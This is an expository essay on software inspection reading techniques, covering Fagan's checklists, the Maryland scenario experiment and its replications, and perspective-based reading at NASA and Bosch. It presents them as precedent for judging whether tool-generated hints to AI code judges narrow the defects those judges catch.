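# Software inspection checklists as a precedent for giving hints to AI judges

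## Inspections, checklists, AI judges and hints

In a software inspection, reviewers read a program, or a document that describes one, in an organised way to find defects. A defect is any error that a reviewer ought to report. The practice took its standard form at IBM in the 1970s and used checklists from the start. A checklist is a fixed list of questions that reviewers answer as they read. Researchers have since tested whether checklists, and the more elaborate reading procedures that followed them, help reviewers find more defects.

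An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess a piece of work, here mostly code, and to report its defects or give it a score. Engineers have begun to include reading aids in these prompts. A good aid should help the judge report more defects, but it might also draw the judge's attention away from everything the aid leaves out. Critics of checklists had the same worry about human reviewers decades earlier.

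### Fagan's inspection

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), described an inspection as five operations for a team of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for organisations that wanted to adopt the method, put a planning step in front. The full sequence runs like this:

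1. Planning: the moderator, a competent programmer who ideally comes from another project, picks the inspectors, fixes the dates and makes sure that everyone has the material.
2. Overview: the designer explains the work to the team. Teams usually skip this step for code, because they already know the design.
3. Individual reading, which Fagan called preparation: each inspector works through the material alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections turned up.
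4. Meeting: one member, the "reader", goes through the material aloud in his or her own words, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator writes it down with its type and severity, and nobody tries to solve it on the spot. Two hours is the limit, since teams find fewer errors after that.
5. Repair, or "rework": the author corrects the errors on the moderator's list.
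6. Follow-up: the moderator checks the corrections. If they touch more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan expected teams to find most defects in the meeting. He wrote that inspectors sometimes caught flagrant ones while reading alone, but far fewer. Later researchers came to doubt that the meeting was where most defects were found. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) cites several studies in which the meeting added little. It treats detection as individual work and the meeting as a way to merge the inspectors' lists and remove mistakes. This makes a lone reader with a document and a checklist the natural subject for experiments on reading aids.

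Fagan had little faith in unaided search. People, in his experience, had to be "taught or prompted to find errors effectively". His recipe for a first checklist was to inspect a representative piece of work, sort the errors by type and cause, note the clues that gave each type away, and write the questions from that. The IBM manual likewise advised each site to build its lists from its own error statistics. Some real questions:

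- In Fagan's list for designs: "Are all constants defined?"
- In his list for code: "Is each branch target correct?"
- In IBM's list for COBOL, a language for business programs: "Have ERROR DECLARATIVEs been coded for files likely to have recoverable I/O errors?" (An error declarative is a part of the program that takes over when a file operation fails.)
- In the one-page list of 27 questions that Laitenberger and colleagues gave to C programmers at Bosch Telecom in Germany: "Are the indices of arrays within the specific boundaries?"

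Fagan intended the checklist to focus inspectors' attention on the frequent and expensive types of error.

Fagan's results were good, but they are hard to credit to the checklist. In IBM's own study, later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in a component that had been inspected than in a comparable one reviewed in walk-throughs, which are looser meetings usually run by the code's author. But inspections also had a trained moderator, fixed roles, error statistics and a compulsory follow-up, and Fagan's comparison changed all of these at once. Later experiments that isolated the checklist produced conflicting results on whether it helps.

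### Ways of reading

What an inspector does during step 3 is called a reading technique. The differences between techniques are easier to see with a small invented piece of COBOL that adds up the payments in a payroll file and then calculates the average.

```
40   OPEN INPUT PAY-FILE
41   PERFORM UNTIL END-OF-FILE
42     READ PAY-FILE
43       AT END SET END-OF-FILE TO TRUE
44       NOT AT END ADD PAY-AMOUNT TO TOTAL-PAID
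45     END-READ
46   END-PERFORM
47   CLOSE PAY-FILE
48   DIVIDE TOTAL-PAID BY STAFF-COUNT GIVING AVERAGE-PAY
```

The code has two defects. First, opening a file in COBOL produces a status code, but this program never checks it, so if the payroll file is missing, the program keeps running and the loop may never end. The second defect is in line 48. No line ever adds to STAFF-COUNT, so if it starts at zero, the program divides by zero.

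In ad hoc reading, the reviewer gets the code but no guidance on what to look for or how to look for it, and so must rely on experience and intuition. An experienced COBOL programmer might well spot both defects, while a beginner might well miss them.

A checklist is a fixed list of questions or defect types used for every item under review. One question might be "Are file errors handled?" A reviewer who takes that question seriously will stop at line 40. The checklist will lead the reviewer to line 48 only if its author thought of counters that are never incremented.

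A scenario is a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, and each reviewer in a team gets a different one. A reviewer with a scenario for file handling might mark every line that opens, reads, writes or closes a file, write beside each the number of the line that tests its status, and report any operation whose status is never tested. A colleague would follow a scenario for arithmetic. Each reviewer deliberately reads narrowly, and the team relies on the combination to cover the program.

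In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the document as one of its users and produces something that user would need. Laitenberger and colleagues wrote two perspectives for the Bosch programmers. The code analyst writes a description of what each function does and compares it with the specification. The tester devises test cases and runs them through the code mentally. Each reviewer's instructions contain an introduction on what this user cares about, directions for extracting the relevant information, and a short set of questions to answer with it. A tester reading the payroll program would probably try an ordinary file and a missing one. Tracing the ordinary file leads to the division by zero, and the missing file leads to line 40, although the instructions mention neither defect.

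The literature uses "scenario" somewhat inconsistently. Laitenberger and colleagues use "scenario-based reading" as a broad term that includes perspective-based reading. For questions about attention, the narrower sense of "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect, is more useful, because such a procedure could affect what a reader overlooks quite differently from a procedure for building test cases. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) still defines ad hoc, checklist and perspective-based reading in much the same way, so those terms, at least, have been stable.

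### AI judges and hints

Most programmers today do code review and have never sat in a Fagan meeting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a lightweight alternative that grew out of inspection. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues comment on the lines that concern them. AI judges have become part of this process very quickly.

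*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an AI judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (scoring one candidate, comparing two, or ranking several), the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, a reference answer. The output is a result, such as a score or a ranking, and optionally an explanation and feedback for the author. The explanation matters most for comparison with human inspection, because that is where a judge names defects. Without it, a score of 6 out of 10 might mean that the judge found the unchecked file in line 40, or that it marked the code down for its variable names.

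The main argument for such judges is the volume of work to be evaluated. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because it takes time, specialised knowledge and money. The older automatic methods also have drawbacks, since someone has to write the tests, and measures of textual similarity need a good reference solution. He and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, 27 of which dealt with generated code.

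In summer 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational company. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. Of all respondents, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that a vendor of AI code review paid for. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations run it automatically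 on every pull request.

We can learn a lot about adoption from these figures, but very little about defects. Most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78% said better, 4% worse), but those who used it reported no less trouble keeping up. Neither answer measures the share of defects that the judges caught.

Engineers who do look at what judges miss have turned to hints. A hint is a tool-generated statement about the particular item under review, included in the judge's prompt. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) use the term "analytic hints" for the output of a checker they built at IBM Research for judges of COBOL code. The checker is a conventional program that scans the code for known error patterns and writes a short message for each one it detects. Their judges had particular trouble with omissions,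 such as a missing initialisation or a file operation with no status check. The researchers suggest that language models are better at recognising what is in the input than at noticing what is missing.

For the payroll program, such a message might read, "Line 40 opens a file and never checks the status." The checklist question "Are file errors handled?" applies to any program, and the reviewer still has to find the file operations and decide whether the handling is adequate. The checker does most of that work before the judge starts, so the judge only has to confirm the finding and explain why it matters. Unlike the checklist question, the hint applies only to this program. If the next program checks its files properly, the checker should produce no hint about files, though the question would remain on the checklist.

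Hints of this kind are also used outside IBM and for languages other than COBOL. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists several systems that pair a language model with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. All of them add the analyser's results to the model's context as evidence.

### Four weaknesses of checklists

Laitenberger and colleagues make four criticisms of checklists. Checklists usually draw on past defects from the organisation itself or, failing that, from the literature, so inspectors don't look for types of defect that nobody has detected before and may miss whole classes of them. The list is often too long and rarely comes with concrete instructions for answering its questions. Inspectors don't have to write down their analysis, so nobody else can repeat it and the outcome depends heavily on the individual. Every inspector also has to check everything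 in the document, and the amount of detail can overwhelm them.

The first of these weaknesses matters most for hints. Laitenberger and colleagues offered it as a reason for trying a different technique, before they reported any data, and it has a weak and a strong reading that are easy to confuse. On the weak reading, a checklist does nothing for defects that are not on it. A reviewer who overlooks the division by zero on line 48 would have overlooked it without the list too. On the strong reading, the reviewer would have found it unaided, but missed it because they spent the time looking for file errors or stopped after answering the last question. Only the strong reading describes narrowing, in which the aid itself causes reviewers to detect fewer unlisted defects.

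To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs reviewers who work on the same material without the aid, and needs to count listed and unlisted defects separately. Showing that people with a checklist miss unlisted defects isn't enough, because people without a checklist miss defects too.

There are also reasons to expect a checklist or hint to broaden a review. A reviewer who checks every file operation has to read every part of the program that contains one, and may notice other defects on the way. A judge whose hint already describes the file defect might have more effort left for the arithmetic. An author can also try to prevent narrowing by adding more classes of defect to the list, although that runs into the second and fourth weaknesses. These arguments don't settle the question, and Fandina and colleagues suggested that hints may narrow a judge's coverage.

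### Weighing gains against losses

Fagan measured the success of an inspection by its "error detection efficiency", which is the number of errors the inspection found divided by the number in the product beforehand, times 100. This is the detection rate, the share of known defects that a reviewer or team reports. In 1975, Aetna, an insurance company, inspected a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Fagan therefore put the detection rate at 82% (38 out of 46). Because the rate counts only known defects, any defect discovered later would have lowered it.

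A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist. If the payroll program had an error declarative elsewhere that handled failed file operations, the hint about line 40 would still be true, since no line checks the status, but a judge that reported the missing check as a defect would be raising a false alarm. The detection rate does not count false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged every line would score 100%.

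Targeted defects are those that the checklist, scenario or hint points to, and untargeted defects are all the others. For a reviewer with the hint about line 40, the unchecked file is targeted and the division by zero is untargeted. Let t be the targeted share of all the defects. Let g be the gain, meaning the rise in the detection rate on targeted defects when the reviewer has the aid, and let l be the loss, the fall in the detection rate on untargeted ones. If a reviewer without the aid finds a share a of the targeted defects and a share b of the untargeted ones, the overall detection rate is t × a + (1 − t) × b. With the aid it becomes t × (a + g) + (1 − t) × (b − l). Subtracting the first from the second removes a and b and leaves

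net effect = t × g − (1 − t) × l

On the weak reading of the first weakness, l is zero, so the aid helps whenever g is positive. On the strong reading, l is positive. If the aid also improves the rest of the review, l is negative and the second term adds to the gain.

Two hypothetical programs have 40 defects each. An aid raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points for the defects it targets and lowers it by 10 points for the others. It targets 10 defects in program A and 20 in program B.

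| | Targeted found | Untargeted found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, no aid | 5 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 20 of 40 |
| Program A, with aid | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 20 of 40 |
| Program B, no aid | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Program B, with aid | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 |

In program A, t is 0.25, and the net effect is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0. The loss from narrowing cancels the whole gain, even though g is three times l. In program B, t is 0.5, and the net effect is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, or four more defects out of 40. The aid has no net effect when t equals l / (g + l), which is 0.25 for these numbers. When t is lower, the reviewer would do better without the aid.

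It is hard to know how large t is in practice. The IBM manual gives a sample analysis of 348 errors from code inspections, in which logic errors, design errors and errors in the prologue (the explanatory text at the head of a program) make up 221, or 64%. A team that wrote its checklist around those three types might take t to be 0.64. But the first weakness applies here too, because the analysis includes only errors that inspectors found. If they had been overlooking some class of defect, that class would be missing from the statistics, and then from the checklist, and the true t would be lower than 0.64.

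The formula gives trivial and disastrous defects equal weight, and it omits false alarms and any extra time the aid might take. It does show how an experiment can mislead. Whoever plants the defects in the test programs also sets t, so a single overall detection rate depends partly on that choice, and reporting g and l separately is more informative. If an experimenter plants only defects that the aid covers, t is 1 and the second term vanishes, so even severe narrowing does not affect the result.

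## The Maryland experiment: did focused reviewers miss other defects?

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) describe an experiment with students at the University of Maryland. They gave some reviewers a narrow duty and others a broad one, then separately counted the defects that the narrow reviewers found inside and outside their assigned areas. They expected narrow duties to help. The idea came from two engineers who had spent several years reviewing the design of aircraft software.

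### The argument for narrow duties

Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, described how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed designs while it redeveloped the flight program of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. They criticized ordinary design reviews, in which reviewers received a lot of documentation three or four weeks ahead, read what they could, and then sat through a tutorial and a group discussion. Often no reviewer had a clear responsibility. If everyone tried to look at everything, no part of the design was examined closely. Reviewers who had only a vague idea of the design's goals could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

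Parnas and Weiss split the work into several small reviews, each with its own purpose and kind of reviewer. For the part of the program that communicated with the aircraft's devices, an expert on a device checked whether the designers' assumptions would still hold if another model replaced it. A programmer with experience of such devices checked whether the list of assumptions left out anything that other programs would need. An avionics programmer compared the assumptions with the functions provided, looking for contradictions and gaps. Parnas and Weiss thought that knowing little about the specific devices might even be an advantage in this last review.

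Each reviewer filled in a questionnaire that Parnas and Weiss had worded carefully. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A reviewer can answer it only by finding the assumptions in the document. If the question had been whether such assumptions exist, a reviewer could have written "yes" without reading anything. Many checklist questions have this weaker yes-or-no form, including "Are all constants defined?" from Fagan's list.

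Parnas and Weiss also saw that such focused reading could miss a problem if nobody had written a question about it, so they asked a few extra people for overall reviews. They did not consider that a questionnaire might itself narrow a reviewer's attention. They reported finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but gave no counts and had no comparison group.

### How the experiment worked

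From this argument, Porter and colleagues predicted that if a team's three reviewers had the same broad instructions, they would tend to find the same defects and miss the same ones. Reviewers who each had a different class of defect to find, and a procedure for finding it, should overlap less and together cover more of the document.

The reviewers were 48 graduate students in computer science, more than half of whom had at least two years of industrial experience. They formed 16 teams of three, and each team inspected two requirements documents, which are written before a system is designed and state what it must do. One was a 24-page description of a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and the other was a 31-page description of a car's cruise control. Most of the text was in a formal, table-based notation that the students learned in lectures beforehand.

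Some of the defects were already in the original documents, and the researchers introduced others by accident when they adapted these to a standard format. They found 42 in the water level document and 26 in the cruise control document. Using these defects avoids one problem with planted ones, which is that the experimenter chooses how many of them the aids will cover. But the same researchers wrote the aids and compiled the list of known defects, so they may have been better at spotting the kinds of defect that their aids covered.

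Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a later repetition with professional developers, describe the materials in detail. All reviewers received a classification of defects with two main branches. Omissions were missing functions, performance requirements, interfaces or descriptions of the environment. The other branch contained ambiguous, inconsistent or incorrect information, and information in the wrong section. What else reviewers received depended on their reading technique:

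- Ad hoc readers got nothing more.
- Checklist readers all got the same checklist, which the researchers made by filling in the classification with detailed questions from several industrial checklists.
- Scenario readers each got one of three procedures, and every scenario team had one reader for each. One procedure was for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and another for missing or ambiguous functions.

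Ad hoc readers were responsible for every defect, checklist readers for a large subset, and each scenario reader for a separate part of that subset. After the experiment, the researchers applied the scenarios themselves and estimated that the three together covered about half of the defects that the checklist did.

The ad hoc readers had more help than the name suggests. They knew from the classification what kinds of defect exist, so they differed from the checklist readers mainly in lacking the detailed questions. Reviewers with no guidance might have done worse, and a checklist might then have looked more useful.

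Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours and wrote down every suspected defect. The team then met for up to two more hours and compiled a joint list. In the second round, the teams swapped documents and some also changed technique, but none could go back to ad hoc or checklist reading after using scenarios. In total, the teams did 13 ad hoc inspections, 8 with the checklist and 11 with scenarios.

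### What the teams found

The table gives the average share of the known defects that teams listed, for the Maryland students and for the professionals in the later repetition.

| | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Checklist | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Scenarios | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

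In the water level document, student teams found on average about 24 of the 42 defects with scenarios, 18 with ad hoc reading and 17 with the checklist. In the cruise control document, the averages were about 12, 8 and 6 of the 26 defects. Results varied a lot between teams using the same technique. The best scenario team found 74% of the water level defects and the worst found 40%, and four of the six ad hoc teams did better than that worst team. The differences between techniques were still statistically significant, while neither the order of the documents nor the round had a significant effect.

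Checklist readers were no better than ad hoc readers even at finding the defects that the list covered. The gain, g, was roughly zero, so it could not offset any loss on other defects. This is striking because Porter and Votta call checklists the industry standard, although eight inspections are too few to rule out a small benefit.

The meetings didn't help either. In the student inspections, teams found about 4% of the known defects for the first time at the meeting, but they left out about 7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have persuaded some reviewers that a real defect wasn't one, and that other reviewers may have forgotten a defect or been unable to reconstruct it. So the advantage of scenarios must have come from the two hours of individual reading.

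### The defects outside each scenario

To find out how each scenario affected its readers, Porter and colleagues had to analyse individual readers rather than teams. They labelled every known defect with the readers who were responsible for finding it. For instance, the data-type reader, the checklist readers and the ad hoc readers were responsible for finding a contradiction between two data types, but the other two scenario readers were not. For the defects that a given scenario targeted, they could then compare how many its readers found with how many the ad hoc and checklist readers found. They repeated the comparison for the defects that the scenario did not target, which directly tested whether focusing on some defects made readers miss others.

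Porter and colleagues concluded that reviewers who used scenarios were better at finding the defects their scenarios targeted and "no less effective" at finding the rest. If that is right, there is little reason to worry that this kind of aid makes reviewers miss other defects.

The second half of the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because each scenario had very few readers. Only six student teams read the water level document with scenarios, and each team had one data-type reader. Comparing those six readers with 18 ad hoc readers can easily miss a real loss.

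A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how easily. Suppose that a scenario targets 14 of the 42 defects and leaves 28 untargeted, and that every ad hoc reader has the same chance, 6 in 28, of finding each untargeted defect. Ad hoc readers will then find 6 of the 28 on average, and luck alone will make their totals vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 defects. If a researcher compares six scenario readers with 18 ad hoc readers at the usual 5% significance level, the chances of detecting a real loss are approximately as follows:

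- If the scenario cuts the average from 6 to 3, the researcher will detect the loss nearly nine times in ten.
- If it cuts the average from 6 to 4.5, the researcher will detect the loss about one time in four.

These chances are optimistic because real readers also differ in skill. With a standard deviation of 3 defects, a comparison of this size has about a one in two chance of detecting a scenario that halves the number of untargeted defects its readers find, and about a one in six chance of detecting one that cuts the number by a quarter.

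A low result for a single scenario would also be weak evidence of narrowing. With three scenarios and two documents, there were six groups of scenario readers. Even if scenarios had no effect on untargeted defects, about half of these groups would find fewer of them than the ad hoc readers by chance. The evidence would be stronger if most of the six groups found fewer.

The team results give some reason to think that scenario readers also found defects their scenarios didn't target. According to Porter and Votta, the scenarios left more than half of the 68 defects in the two documents unaddressed, so they targeted at most 33. Yet the average scenario team found about 24 defects in one document and 12 in the other, or 36 in total. Even if teams had found every targeted defect, they would have needed a few untargeted ones to reach that total. They surely missed some targeted defects, so they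 must have found more untargeted ones than that.

Porter and Votta also report the counts for one scenario team that read the water level document. Its three members found 9, 6 and 18 defects individually, a total of 33, but the team's final list had only 23. The team may have lost a few at the meeting, as student teams inspecting this document lost about three on average. Most of the remaining gap must come from defects that more than one member found. No defect belonged to more than one scenario, so whenever two members found the same defect, at least one of them had noticed something outside his or her own scenario. This is a single team, and it shows only that scenario readers did not ignore untargeted defects altogether. They might still have found more of them without a scenario.

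With the same invented numbers, t is 14/42, or one third, and a fall from 6 to 4.5 untargeted defects found makes l about 0.05. The reader then finds more defects overall only if the gain exceeds 0.11, which means finding at least two more of the 14 targeted defects. The loss might matter even less in a team, because some of the defects that were untargeted for the data-type reader were targeted for one of the other two readers, who could catch what the first one missed. This is the reason for combining readers with different duties, but it doesn't help someone who reviews alone with a single scenario, and it doesn't help a team find defects that none of the three scenarios addressed.

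### Professional developers

Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telecommunications equipment, as part of a training course. They used the same documents, checklist and scenarios. The main difference was that the developers could choose when to work, although they still had to finish each task in one sitting and within the same limits.

The professionals found fewer defects than the students in all six combinations of technique and document, but scenarios again performed best. Porter and Votta report that, averaged over both documents, the professionals found 21% of the defects with the other two techniques and 38% with scenarios. The corresponding figures for the students were 35% and 51%.

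Checklists did even worse than before. The two professional checklist teams that read the water level document each found 17% of its defects, and the two that read the cruise control document found 12% and 19%. Ad hoc reading was significantly better than checklist reading among the professionals, whereas the difference among the students could have been due to chance. However, only two professional teams used each reading method on each document, so one weak team could have shifted an average considerably.

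We can't tell from that result whether the checklist narrowed what the professionals looked for, because Porter and Votta analysed the team totals and the meetings and did not separate targeted from untargeted defects. The checklist might have drawn the professionals away from defects that it left out, or it might just as easily have slowed them down, so that they found fewer defects of every kind in their two hours. For the same reason, the repetition supports the original finding that scenarios help teams, but doesn't test the finding that scenario readers don't miss more of the untargeted defects.

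### The replications in Europe

The Maryland researchers shared their materials, and three European universities repeated the experiment. Their results were much less favourable to scenarios (summarised in Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000, *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*).

| Location | Participants | Scenarios compared with | Did scenarios raise the detection rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, United States | 18 professionals | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
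| Bari, Italy | 30 students | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde, Scotland | 50 students | Checklist | Only for the cruise control document |
| Linköping, Sweden | 24 students | Checklist | No |

The Bari study, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, is the most relevant to narrowing. It found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. According to Regnell and colleagues, the scenario readers were no better than the others at finding the defects their scenarios targeted, and all three techniques had similar detection rates for the other defects. Since the scenarios didn't help readers find even the targeted defects, they may hardly have changed how people read. The similar rates for other defects are therefore weak evidence about whether an aid that works would narrow reviewers' attention.

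Fusaro and colleagues listed several hypotheses that might explain their negative result. They also had difficulty applying the Maryland materials in their own setting, which they attributed to differences in culture and skills.

The Linköping researchers added defects to the list of known ones, which matters for the Maryland results too. If the scenarios did not target most of the defects missing from the original list, the original comparison was less likely to detect any tendency of scenario readers to overlook untargeted defects, because missing an unlisted defect did not lower a reader's score. It is unclear whether the scenarios targeted them.

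Small experiments can disagree by chance, and a result that falls short of significance in one of them may still be compatible with a real benefit. Hayes (1999), in *Research synthesis in software engineering*, therefore combined the Maryland experiment and its four replications in a meta-analysis, which compares the size of the effect in each experiment as well as its significance. As Regnell and colleagues report, the effects were too different to treat as repeated measurements of one underlying effect. The two American experiments resembled each other most, and there were two suggestions as to why:

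- The American participants were more familiar with the notation of the documents.
- Cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones, so the Americans had a better idea of what the system was supposed to do.

Regnell and colleagues note that the existing data can't be used to test either suggestion. The one about notation is plausible, since a reader who struggles to understand a table will have little time left for a procedure that depends on it. The one about cars fits poorly with the Strathclyde result. The Scottish students benefited from scenarios only on the cruise control document, which is where Europeans' unfamiliarity with cruise control should have made scenarios fail.

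The two groups of experiments also differ in who ran them. Porter and Votta took part in both American experiments, while other researchers ran the three in Europe. People who have written a set of scenarios may teach them better and convey more confidence in them. The advantage would then be real but hard to transfer, which is a reason to give the European results at least as much weight as the repetition at Lucent.

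Where scenarios did help, it is hard to say why, because a Maryland scenario gave its reader both a narrower duty than the checklist did and steps to follow. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of the steps in an experiment with 43 graduate students at Bari. Some students used perspective-based scenarios, and others used focused checklists written for the same perspectives but without the steps. The researchers found no evidence that the steps affected the number of defects students detected or their efficiency, and students were more willing to accept the focused checklists. The Maryland teams may therefore have benefited mainly from dividing up the work, and a short list of questions for each reader might have worked as well as the steps. But the original scenarios had also failed to help at Bari, so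 the experiment might have come out differently at Maryland.

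## Perspective-based reading at NASA and Bosch

Perspective-based reading gives the reader the role of someone who will use the document, whereas a Maryland scenario directed its reader to a class of defect. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried the method on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who wrote software for calculating the movements of spacecraft. Each developer read requirements documents as a tester, a designer or a user. Testers designed tests, designers drafted a high-level design, and users wrote a user's manual.

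### The tester's procedure

The tester takes the requirements one at a time. For each, he or she makes up one or more tests that would show whether the finished program meets it, and meanwhile answers five questions:

1. Is there enough information to identify the item under test and to decide what counts as passing?
2. Would a similar test for some other requirement give a contradictory result?
3. Will the test yield the correct value in the correct units?
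4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application?

In an invented example, one requirement for a parking garage says that the gate opens whenever there is a free space, and another, several pages later, reserves the last ten spaces for drivers with monthly tickets. A tester working on the first requirement might imagine a garage with ten free spaces and a driver without a monthly ticket, in which case the gate should open. In a similar test for the second requirement, the gate should stay shut. Question 2 is about this kind of conflict. A yes-or-no checklist question about consistency would not make a reader compare the two requirements.

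These questions are fairly broad, and question 5 could reveal almost any defect. Basili and colleagues nevertheless intended each reader to have a somewhat narrow focus. They expected a reader with one user's needs in mind to examine the document more deeply but not to cover all of it, and they relied on the team to cover the whole document.

### Why narrow readers can make a better team

Suppose that one reader finds a given defect with probability p1 and another with probability p2, and that they work independently. Both miss it with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

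1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Two generalists who each find any defect with probability 0.5 will together find 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the defects. If the defects fall into two classes of equal size, and each reader instead specializes in a different class, finding 0.8 of the defects in that class and 0.2 of those in the other, each still finds half of the defects on average. But together they find 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84, because every defect now has one reader who is good at finding it.

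The gain g and the loss l from the first section fit into this calculation. If a generalist finds every defect with probability p, a specialist finds the targeted class with probability p + g and the other class with probability p − l. The specialists both miss a defect with probability (1 − p − g)(1 − p + l), and the generalists with probability (1 − p)². Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of the specialist team:

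(1 − p)(g − l) + g × l

In the example, g and l are both 0.3, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.09, which is the difference between 0.84 and 0.75. If gain and loss were equal and each reader's aid targeted half the defects, a reader working alone would find no more defects with the aid, but a pair of such readers would find more.

A pair of specialists can also find fewer defects than a pair of generalists. Laitenberger and colleagues, who tested the method at Bosch, give an example using the same model in an appendix to their study. Each generalist again finds half of the defects, while each specialist finds 0.6 of the defects in their own class and only 0.1 of those in the other. Together the specialists find 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 of the defects, compared with 0.75 for the generalists, because specializing lowers each reader's detection rate by 0.4 in the other class and raises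 it by only 0.1 in their own.

They also used the model to show that perspectives can work without reducing overlap, meaning the defects that both readers find. Supporters of the method had often argued that it works by reducing overlap. In another of the appendix's examples, each specialist finds 80% of the defects in their own class and 46% of those in the other. The specialists overlap on 37% of all defects and the generalists on 25%, yet the specialist team finds 89% in total. Low overlap alone doesn't show that a team is effective, since two readers who find almost nothing will also overlap very little.

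All these examples make the generous assumption that every defect is of a type that one of the two specialists targets. Suppose there is also a class that neither targets, and that the specialists in the first pair each find 20% of it. Together they find only 36% of that class. If it contains more than about 19% of all defects, the generalists do better overall.

The assumption that readers work independently is also too simple, because some defects are easier than others for everybody. If each generalist finds 90% of an easy half and 10% of a hard half, the average is still 50%, but a pair finds only 59% of the defects instead of 75%, because both mostly find the same easy ones. Specialists could do much better if their instructions make different defects easy for different readers.

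### The NASA study

Basili and colleagues ran their experiment with 12 volunteer developers in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995, and treated the first run as a pilot. Each developer read two general documents, describing a cash machine and a parking garage, and two from NASA's own field. The general documents had 29 and 27 planted defects, and the NASA documents had 15 each. On the first day, the developers read one document of each kind with their usual technique. Two days later, they each learned one of the three perspectives and applied it to the other two documents.

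The usual technique lay somewhere between ad hoc reading and a checklist, because it had developed over the years around types of concern that the laboratory's reviewers had learned to recognise.

The researchers simulated teams, without holding any meetings, by pooling the defects that three individuals had found. They then averaged the results over all possible teams. A perspective team had one tester, one designer and one user. The table shows the percentage of planted defects found.

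| Run and documents | Individuals, usual | Individuals, perspectives | Teams, usual | Teams, perspectives | p-value for teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 | 0.43 |
| 1995, general | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 0.039 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by swapping developers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way and recalculating the teams' results each time. If the technique made no difference, the real arrangement would be equally likely to take any rank among these. For the general documents in 1995, the real arrangement ranked second out of 3,003.

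This procedure accounts for chance but not for the order of the techniques. The researchers had everyone use the new method second because developers who had just learned a perspective might not be able to go back to their usual way of reading, and because a group that never learned the method would have gained nothing for its time. But by the second day, all the developers had also practised finding planted defects, so the experiment could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of the perspectives. The developers got no feedback on their results and read new documents each time, which should have limited what they could learn. Measuring any remaining practice effect would have required a group that used the usual technique on both days, which Basili and colleagues suggested adding in a later experiment.

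The timetable was also a problem, because the developers read the general documents in the afternoon on the first day and in the morning on the second. They may have been tired when they used their usual technique and fresh when they used a perspective. The times were reversed for the NASA documents. The gains were larger for the general documents in both runs, and the researchers thought it plausible that fatigue had contributed.

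The circumstances of the reading seem to have mattered far more than the technique. Simulated teams using the usual technique found 30% of the defects in the NASA documents in 1994 and 79% in 1995, an increase of 49 percentage points. Perspectives added only six points in 1995. Between the runs, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, removed some unintended inconsistencies, added a training session on a similar document, and moved the developers from their own desks to a classroom. The participants were different too, so it is impossible to say which change helped most.

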